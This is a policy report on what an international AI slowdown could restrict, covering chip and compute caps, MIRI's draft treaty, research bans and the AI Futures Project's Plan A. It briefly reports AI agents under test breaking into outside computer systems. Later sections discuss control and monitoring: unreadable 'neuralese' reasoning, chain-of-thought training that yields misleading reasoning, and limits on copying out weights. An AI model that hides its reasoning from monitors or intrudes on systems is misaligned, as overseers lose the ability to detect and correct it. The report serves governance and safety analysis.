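# What an internationally enforced AI slowdown would restrict

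## What can be restricted in AI development

An AI slowdown is an agreed reduction in the pace of AI progress, ranging from slightly slower improvement to a complete halt. In an internationally enforced slowdown, several governments accept the same limits for some years and check each other's compliance. Most advocates want time to make advanced AI safe before more capable systems arrive, and some also want time for labour markets and institutions to adapt. The case for an international slowdown rests largely on competition. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone. It argued that an agreement between the two countries could add years, and potentially decades, to the time available.

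An agreement to limit AI has to name a specific input, activity or result that somebody can check, and the word "pause" does not specify which. Two voluntary pauses in the summer of 2026 restricted quite different things, although both followed incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Fortune (2026), in a comparison of the two companies, described reinforcement learning as training in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued in the meantime, Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the announcement. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning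 run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported a further pause in September.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated task on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. The company also interrupted some cybersecurity tests. In April, it had frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month.

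A company that pauses itself can leave such terms vague because it judges its own compliance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. That definition may be enough for one laboratory, but two rival governments would have to agree on the standard and on who decides whether a developer has met it, and an inspector would struggle to apply a phrase like "higher-risk environments". Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which in its view should be "legible and verifiable". Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, similarly distinguishes individual from collective "capability restraint". An international agreement is the hardest case of collective restraint.

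### From chips to users

The places where a rule could act follow the order in which a developer builds and uses a model.

Governments could limit how many AI chips factories make, register where the chips go, or inspect the data centres that hold them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) graded such measures by technological readiness. They saw no technical hurdle to tracking shipments or verifying that a chip factory has shut down, but gave their lowest grade to chips that securely report their own location. Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated worldwide sales up to the end of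 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents and the capacity OpenAI used at about 1.7 million.

A limit on chips would restrict much more than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, recommender systems, and models for images, biology or robotics. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) rejects data-centre moratoriums for this reason. But Barnett and his co-authors see an advantage in halting production of new cutting-edge chips, because rival states could easily verify the halt and would avoid the harder job of monitoring what existing chips do.

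The next stage is exploration, when researchers try ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models for internal use only, before they commit to a large run. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to build better models, including these experiments and the training runs that follow. Much of this work aims at algorithmic progress, which is an improvement in methods or data that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. If new methods need only a third of the compute that a base year's methods needed, a training run that uses them has three times as much "effective compute" as actual compute. Rules at this stage could cap a company's yearly R&D compute, prohibit particular lines of research, or require developers to publish what they find.

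The final training run produces the model that gets a name. Its size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is a total, whereas FLOP/s is a rate. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. As an illustration, take 50,000 of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% of that peak:

50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

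A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute used for a training run or for a stated purpose. Calero mentions 10²⁷ FLOP per run as an example, which the cluster above would need a little over two years to reach. A per-run cap still allows a developer to own a large cluster and run many smaller jobs on it.

After a model has learned from a large body of data, it goes through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The August pauses mainly affected this stage. Many proposals depend on distinguishing training from inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Post-training blurs that distinction. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce a great many attempts before they can be rewarded, so much of the work is inference. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat the capacity to restrict post-training as separate from the capacities to restrict training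 and inference. If an agreement's cap counted only the first, data-heavy phase, it would not cover post-training.

Once training ends, the developer can sell access to the model, use it in-house, or both. In-house, the model can help build its successor by writing code, running experiments and generating data. A rule could keep the newest models out of AI research. It could also set an inference floor, a minimum share of compute that a developer must devote to outside customers, which leaves less for research. The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing at roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Deployment rules instead restrict the sale or release of models to the public.

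Rules can also restrict a model's capabilities or risk rather than the inputs used to build it. A capability ceiling limits how capable a model may be, as measured by tests. A limit on risk could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Both address people's concerns more directly than a limit on computing operations does, but both depend on the quality of the tests and of the people who judge them.

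### How one developer divided its compute

How much a rule restricts depends on how much compute developers use at the stage it covers. The best-known figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports of documents seen by investors put its compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research spending in 2024 $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from about that period, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost roughly $500 million.

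Calero's statement that final training runs make up only about 10% of R&D compute comes from these figures. They show that final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, other R&D took about two thirds, and inference took the remaining quarter or so. A cap on final runs alone would not have restricted most of the research budget. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring that at least 70% of compute go to inference, which would have forced OpenAI to cut the R&D share from almost three quarters to less than a third.

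Calero warns that the 10% comes from one estimate for one laboratory in one year, with some support from smaller Chinese companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides that support, using the stock-market filings of two such companies. It puts final runs at 22.6% of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, against 9.6% for OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends on a guess about one video model; without that model family, it falls to about 12%. These are all shares of spending, not of FLOP. The final runs' share of operations performed is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

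The finding that final runs use a minority of compute seems fairly safe for the period it covers, but it is much less clear whether the 10% figure still holds at the frontier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, about seven times the 2024 total, and reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of model development. Basing a treaty's numbers on the 2024 split would therefore be a considerable risk.

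### Targets and levers

Two published classifications organize these options. Calero sorts them by four targets, which are layers of the supply chain, and three levers: caps, taxes and regulation. He uses "regulation" for everything from licensing to liability. The AI Futures Project lists eight targets and treats the method of enforcement, the authority, the auditor and the auditor's access as separate choices. The table matches the two lists to the stages above.

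| Stage | Calero | AI Futures Project | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Compute infrastructure | Compute supply | Halt production of new AI chips |
| Research | AI R&D | Compute allocations; use of AI for AI R&D; human researchers; incentives to do research | Cap yearly R&D compute |
| Training run | Training | No separate entry | Cap FLOP per run |
| Deployment | Deployment and inference | Public deployments | Tax the most capable models |
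| Results | No separate target | Capability measurements; risk assessments | Set a capability ceiling |

The lists differ most in the last row. Calero would handle results through regulation, but he doubts that lawmakers could define the risks well enough, given how widely experts disagree about them. The AI Futures Project considers compute and capability imperfect proxies for risk. It would ideally limit risk directly, but considers this hard to do competently. The levers also overlap. Calero notes that a licensing rule requiring a sufficiently strict safety case works much like a cap on training.

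His rule for choosing between caps and taxes depends on how harm grows as capabilities increase. A tax fixes the price of compute, but nobody knows exactly how much companies will still buy. A cap removes that uncertainty by fixing the quantity, though its cost to industry is then uncertain. If harm jumps once capabilities pass some point, as it might with a system that escapes human control, even a modest overshoot could be disastrous, so a cap is better. If harm grows smoothly, as Calero expects of unemployment, an overshoot does limited damage, and a tax has the advantage of letting the most valuable uses continue while the less valuable ones drop out.

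The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A cap protects against a sudden harm only if it is set below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and nobody knows what that level is. To address this, Calero proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow, so that tests can catch a dangerous capability as it emerges. He also concedes an exception in the case of a tax, since the companies willing to pay most for compute may be doing the riskiest work, such as using AI to speed up AI research.

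Any restriction on one stage of AI development lets the earlier stages continue. If a treaty forbids large training runs for six months while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers will have better tools when it ends, and capabilities may then rise faster than before. This stock of unused hardware or methods is called an overhang. According to Calero, an overhang also makes enforcement harder, because reaching the forbidden level costs less every year and the reward for cheating grows. He adds that a five-year restriction might reduce demand for chips and so slow the build-up, but he is not confident of this.

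### What governments have agreed

No international agreement in force limits any of these targets. In the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter of summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The letter does not specify what a slowdown would restrict. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary.

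The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in late September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely apart from the name. Under both, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described no limit on compute, research or deployment.

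So far, there are only proposals for what a binding agreement would restrict. MIRI's draft agreement would cap training compute and ban research that makes the cap easier to get around. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's international proposal, includes total research transparency, which would require developers to make frontier AI research public. Other proposals would limit the compute and AI systems that developers may use for research, freeze capabilities, cap risk, or restrict deployment.

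Five tests distinguish these positions. A restriction should slow progress by a useful amount, and inspectors should be able to verify it. It should leave little room for leakage, whether through activities the rules do not cover or through a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the inspectors. It should also limit the harm it causes, including the loss of useful AI that poses little danger, and allow safety research to continue. Carlsmith points out that the most extreme proposals, which shut down nearly all AI development, can fail this last test because they may also stop the alignment research that a slowdown is supposed to allow time for.

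## Capping training compute and banning frontier research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's draft agreement, written as treaty articles with commentary. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The draft restricts both training compute and research because, they argue, restricting only one would let capabilities keep rising through the other.

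### The limits on training and chips

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and may be monitored, while smaller runs need no permission. Post-training has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP, which MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats. Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

The post-training limit mainly concerns existing models. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run them. Governments could not realistically stop people from running those models, but they could forbid large modifications. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4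 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would allow further training equal to 2.5% of the original compute. The definition of a training run also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid the cap by moving work out of the first, data-heavy phase.

A developer who wants to train in the monitored band must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist. They may ask for copies of the model during training, and the agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

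The draft defines a cluster broadly, to stop owners from splitting one up on paper. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast network links, or work jointly on a task. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit. The draft also limits total memory, to prevent training spread across many small clusters. Owners would keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

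In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gave the limit as eight H100-equivalents. The November draft doubled it to 16, partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford. MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

### How long sixteen chips would take

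The limits on chips and on FLOP are meant to work together: a cluster small enough to escape monitoring should also be too slow to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and run at 50% of their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, or roughly 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Sixteen of them therefore deliver

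16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Dividing 10²² FLOP by this rate gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The table repeats the calculation for the other limits and two well-known models, and adds times for 16-bit training at the same 50% utilisation.

| Training compute | Limit or model | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 16 H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin | 7.3 days | 15 days |
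| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training limit | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition begins | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 years | 16 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 (estimate) | 40 years | 80 years |

The draft counts the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to low-precision numbers would not help a developer stay under the cap.

The chip rule protects the training limit for new models well. Somebody with 16 undeclared chips could pass the monitoring threshold within a week or two, but would need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A large developer with the previous section's illustrative cluster of 50,000 H100s would need less than 19 hours. The chip rule protects the post-training limit less well, because an owner of 16 unmonitored chips could exceed it in about ten weeks if the model fits into the chips' memory.

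The cap is lower than the compute used to train some models that were already public when MIRI proposed it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. The agreement would therefore prevent developers from training GPT-4 again from scratch, but people could keep using the existing model.

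### What research the draft would ban

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine inspectors' ability to check compliance. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP thresholds;
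- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research office within the agreement's technical body would classify this work as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled research if they made it available for review. Banned research would be illegal, and so would funding it, teaching it, publishing it or supplying chips for it. The office could move the boundary as the field changes. Under Article IX, each country would set up or empower an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and receive reports from people who make a prohibited discovery by accident. Article IX also provides for interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside selected organisations.

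The draft allows and encourages research on specific applications, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The technical body may also grant exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

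The whitelist connects the research ban to the training rules. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only methods that the technical body has already approved. Using a new algorithm in such a run would itself break the rules, and would suggest that somebody had done prohibited research. Below 10²² FLOP, no inspector examines the code, so the list has no effect there.

Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its FLOP and chip limits are the same, but its research ban is wider. It restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into approaches to AI other than machine learning, whereas the November draft would extend its ban only to approaches that seem likely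 to lead to superintelligence. Its approval procedure is looser. It has no whitelist, and a training run in the middle band may go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days.

Ordinary use of existing AI would continue under both versions. Companies could keep serving the models they have, and chip factories could keep producing under supervision. Scher and colleagues allow this because, as of August 2025, they did not think running existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. They accept that governments would need to control inference as well as training if a model could automate much of AI development. This may be the most outdated part of the draft. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.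 If so, allowing existing models to run would also allow them to keep doing AI research, and the research ban would have to cover everyday inference.

### From a cap alone to a cap with a research ban

Before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). He also set a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers would have to follow safety regulations such as outside audits and risk assessments. His treaty was stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because it banned possessing and using systems above the moratorium threshold as well as developing them. As worded, it would have required taking GPT-4 out of service.

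Miotti knew that better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, so he proposed lowering the thresholds over time and reviewing them at least once a year. His treaty prohibits developing human-level AI or superintelligence but does not ban research into more efficient methods.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that adjusting thresholds is not enough, for three reasons. The first is that algorithms keep improving. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and which the team considers morally undesirable in any case.

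The second reason is the possibility of sudden breakthroughs. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress at once. Governments would at least be able to see steady improvement making the agreement unstable, but a breakthrough might come without warning, and an annual review of the kind Miotti proposed could come too late.

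The third reason is that a different approach to AI might succeed with far less compute than deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks. A cap on FLOP would do little to prevent this. MIRI's researchers note that humans learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. They do not identify an approach that is close to succeeding.

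The first reason seems the strongest, because it assumes only that a trend continues. If it does, a fixed cap would become less effective, and lowering the cap could work for perhaps two or three years before the chip limit became absurdly small. Miotti's simpler treaty might therefore be enough for a short slowdown, barring a breakthrough, but the decades-long halt MIRI has in mind appears to need some control over research.

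### Whether the ban could be narrow

Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they hope that this ban would do negligible damage outside AI, "even if it must be somewhat broad within AI". It is unlikely to be narrow within AI, because much machine-learning research serves several purposes. For example, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) may help with both medical images and chatbots. The draft exempts applied work only if it does not improve general capabilities, and a researcher may not know whether it will before running the experiment.

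Article VIII covers training methods that would raise capabilities "significantly" or cut compute "dramatically". A method that saves 5% of the compute does neither, yet about 21 independent savings of that size would together roughly triple efficiency. Read literally, the article would cover a breakthrough like the transformer but miss much of the slow progress that is MIRI's first reason for having a ban. The commentary on the article is broader and says the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. The website version puts most of that broader scope into the treaty itself. This would cover the slow progress, but it would also restrict a large part of ordinary machine-learning research.

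The compute limits alone would only partly restrict algorithmic research. Scher's 2026 paper cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Experiments of that size would need neither approval nor monitored chips under MIRI's draft, so only the research ban would prevent them. But the paper also reports that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail at larger scale, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. A researcher could not test such ideas properly without approval. The cap would therefore slow some algorithmic research even without a ban, though probably not the half that needs few chips.

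Some prohibitions could be narrow. Research on chip design and manufacturing has a recognisable purpose and involves a small number of specialised companies. Work on training across scattered sites is also fairly easy to identify, although it has legitimate uses. Research on general training methods, the main target, is much harder to separate from other work. Governments would probably have to choose between a narrow ban that allows gradual progress in these methods and a broad ban with many exceptions.

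Scher leaves this choice open in the 2026 paper, which studies how to verify a ban without deciding what it should contain. He informally estimates that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, a ban could slow progress a great deal even with unclear boundaries, because most researchers and investors would avoid work near them. Some of that work would be legal, so the ban would presumably discourage more research than its text prohibits.

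The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 offers some precedent for restricting a field in this way. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private work. MIRI's proposed research office would play a similar role for AI, ruling on individual cases. Scher said in his 2025 talk that it remains unclear whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. The comparison is also imperfect because the relevant knowledge of AI is already spread across private companies, as the draft's commentary acknowledges.

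### Why the cap is so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting training compute instead, though nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system either. In his talk, Scher compared AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where it makes sense to brake early because the driver cannot see the edge.

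The argument for a low cap is that if it proves too strict, the world loses useful models only until governments raise it. If the cap is too high, a developer may train a system that nobody can control, and lowering the cap afterwards would not undo this. A low cap also leaves a margin for algorithmic progress made before the agreement takes effect or in spite of the ban. The MIRI team chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models trained with less compute to be safe with mid-2025 algorithms. They point out that arms agreements have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, obliged the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

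DeepSeek-V3, which the draft's commentary places near the state of the art in August 2025, used only three times as much compute as the cap allows. If efficiency triples each year, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could have matched it by August 2026. MIRI expects such gains and treats its numbers as starting points for negotiation. But by the same cautious reasoning, an agreement signed several years from now would need a lower cap than the draft's.

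Under the cap, developers could no longer train general-purpose models of a size that was common in 2025. They could update existing models only within the post-training limit, and those models would gradually become outdated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, giving up the American lead in AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that tests would reveal danger in time, has much less reason to accept a cap at this level.

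Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) shares the aim of preventing superintelligence but sets a much higher training cap. Aguirre wants governments to block AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence, and to favor powerful, trustworthy tools that people direct. A higher cap leaves more room for such tools, but it is also more likely to allow a dangerous system if the danger begins at less compute than expected. Calero's example of 10²⁷ FLOP is 1,000 times MIRI's cap, a difference equal to more than six years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three per year. A cap at that level would have allowed every model mentioned in this section, so it would mostly affect future systems. MIRI's cap would stop the training of models that people already use safely, but it would leave a wider margin below the unknown level at which training becomes dangerous.

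### When the restrictions would end

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold together:

- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has solved its problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
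- a cautious development project is in place under global monitoring.

Governments could add their own requirements, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. The MIRI team think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that can last much longer. They also foresee that it might fail early. If leaders came to believe that a covert project was close to superintelligence, they might consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

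Under Miotti's simpler condition, an international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Both proposals set numerical rules for entering the slowdown but rely on expert judgement to decide when it ends. Neither specifies how much evidence would be enough, and the experts who would have to agree already differ widely about how hard alignment is. MIRI's conditions also pose a practical problem, because researchers would have to build their record of success mostly on models no larger than those that existed when the halt began.

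## Letting compute grow or letting algorithms improve

MIRI's draft would restrict both computing power and the methods for using it, the two inputs that make AI more capable. Two other proposals would each restrict mainly one input and let the other grow. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), governments slow algorithmic progress while the world's stock of chips keeps rising. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, leans toward stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly.

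Both groups want a slowdown, and Forethought calls itself sympathetic to Plan A. They differ mainly over what would happen if the agreement collapsed.

### How Plan A would proceed

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario that its authors recommend rather than predict. They think companies would otherwise build superintelligence in 2030. In the scenario, American and Chinese decisions delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it but speaks only for himself, outlines the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

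The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring technology for those data centres would take one or two years to prepare, so in the meantime governments impose a cruder rule, banning all compute-intensive AI research and development, including new training runs, for about six months in 2029. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), a supplement by the same team, compares this halt to MIRI's proposal. Inspectors could enforce the halt through declarations of compute and physical visits. They would not need to see anyone's algorithms, because no large-scale research would be going on.

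In the early 2030s, training resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The existing companies still train the models and sell them worldwide. Governments limit how fast algorithms improve, so most of the gains come from larger training runs. In the mid-2030s, development stops again when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and these systems spend several years working on alignment. People allow anything more capable only when they are confident that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040.

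| Period in the scenario | What governments prohibit | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2029, for about six months | All compute-intensive AI research and development | Use of existing models |
| Early 2030s | Models above the rising ceiling; algorithms judged too dangerous; training outside audited data centres | Larger training runs, published research, commercial use |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | Models beyond the level of top human experts | Growth in compute; wide use of existing models, including for alignment research |

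Plan A keeps an indefinite halt as an alternative, called Plan S, but prefers to resume, mainly because it does not expect an agreement to last. Astral Codex Ten gives examples from arms control. Russia and the United States kept nuclear limits for a few decades before the last treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A covert project might also catch up eventually, and better chips and algorithms might bring dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory. Plan A therefore wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, whereas MIRI wants one that can last much longer.

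### Why larger models might be safer than more efficient ones

A developer can get a hundred times as much effective compute either by using a hundred times as many chips with familiar methods or by keeping the same chips and making its methods a hundred times more efficient. The two resulting models might be equally capable, but researchers would know more about how to supervise the one built with more chips, because it would resemble its predecessors.

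The main example is readable reasoning. Today's most capable models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read those steps and may notice a plan to cheat or deceive before the model acts on it. A model could instead pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, which researchers call "neuralese". Such lists can hold far more information than a written word, so neuralese might let a smaller model do the work of a larger one. But nobody could simply read its reasoning.

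Plan A relies on this kind of supervision during the 2030s. Its safety case for expert-level models rests mainly on "control", which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries. The models stay inside secured data centres, AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and people examine anything suspicious. If the models' reasoning became unreadable, the monitors could judge them only by their actions. Forethought agrees that growth through compute is probably safer in this respect and calls the advantage "a big deal".

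Some evidence suggests that readable reasoning is still the norm. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a staff member of METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all stated in a recent inquiry that they did not use neuralese. But it also reports that several companies have accidentally trained on their models' chains of thought. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Keeping the familiar architecture therefore keeps the reasoning readable but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

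Competition also makes it harder to keep reasoning readable. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that each company has an incentive to study neuralese, even if its researchers would rather not, because a rival may develop it first. The plan would counter this incentive by making any neuralese discovery worthless as a trade secret.

### Making research public

Under total research transparency, the public could see nearly all frontier AI research, including code, algorithms and records of experiments. The weights, some of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret.

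The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides data centres into two types. Inference data centres run only approved models. Research data centres can train new ones, and American and Chinese monitors record what happens in them. Weights go into a store that nobody, including the company's own staff, can read directly. Code, prompts and chains of thought go into a second store, and anybody can request material from it. Whatever leaves the site also goes into a free public database. Members of the public could also buy compute inside a research data centre and run experiments on half-trained models.

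To prevent theft of the weights, the authors would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auction the right to use that bandwidth. At that rate, copying out 10 terabytes would take less than four months. Astral Codex Ten says that copying the weights out over the network would take decades, but this holds only for extremely large models or a tighter limit, because about 600 terabytes could be moved in two decades. The public record of all outgoing data would provide some further protection.

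The authors accept that published algorithms would help covert projects. They compare total transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a secure site but can go home, and the public sees redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", the people inside may not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The table gives the authors' estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak. They describe these estimates as very rough and say they are not security experts. The last column illustrates how much efficiency a covert project could gain if legal developers made their methods 100 times more efficient. It applies the leaked share to the orders of magnitude gained, so a 67% leak gives 100^0.67 ≈ 22.

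| Arrangement | Estimated share that leaks | Covert project's gain from a 100-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 9-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2-fold |

Their main defence against leaks is to have fewer discoveries to leak. Governments would limit algorithmic progress directly. As a second layer of defence, companies would have less reason to pay for research that their competitors could copy at once. On the same reading of the estimates, total transparency would have to reduce algorithmic progress by about 30% to leak no more than filtered transparency does, which seems achievable. To match algorithmic security, it would have to reduce progress by almost 80%. The loss of trade secrets would probably not slow progress that much on its own, since academics have always published for reputation and a company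 can still profit from being first.

They prefer total transparency because they worry more about poor regulation than about covert projects. If research stays secret, officials judging a safety case can consult few informed people outside the company they regulate. If it is public, rival companies and academics can look for mistakes. Many more alignment researchers could also work with the latest models.

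METR's experience supports part of this argument. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR's staff had to justify in advance why each piece of information they wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI. They could ask about dangers they already had in mind, but could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the answers. When more people saw the material, they raised considerations that the group had missed. This is good evidence that secrecy weakens outside assessment, but weaker evidence for full publication, because independent auditors with much broader access might have found many of the same problems.

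Openness also has considerable drawbacks. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* concedes that companies might avoid safety experiments whose results would embarrass them if they could no longer keep those results private. Planned Obsolescence adds that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR author expects the world to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditing.

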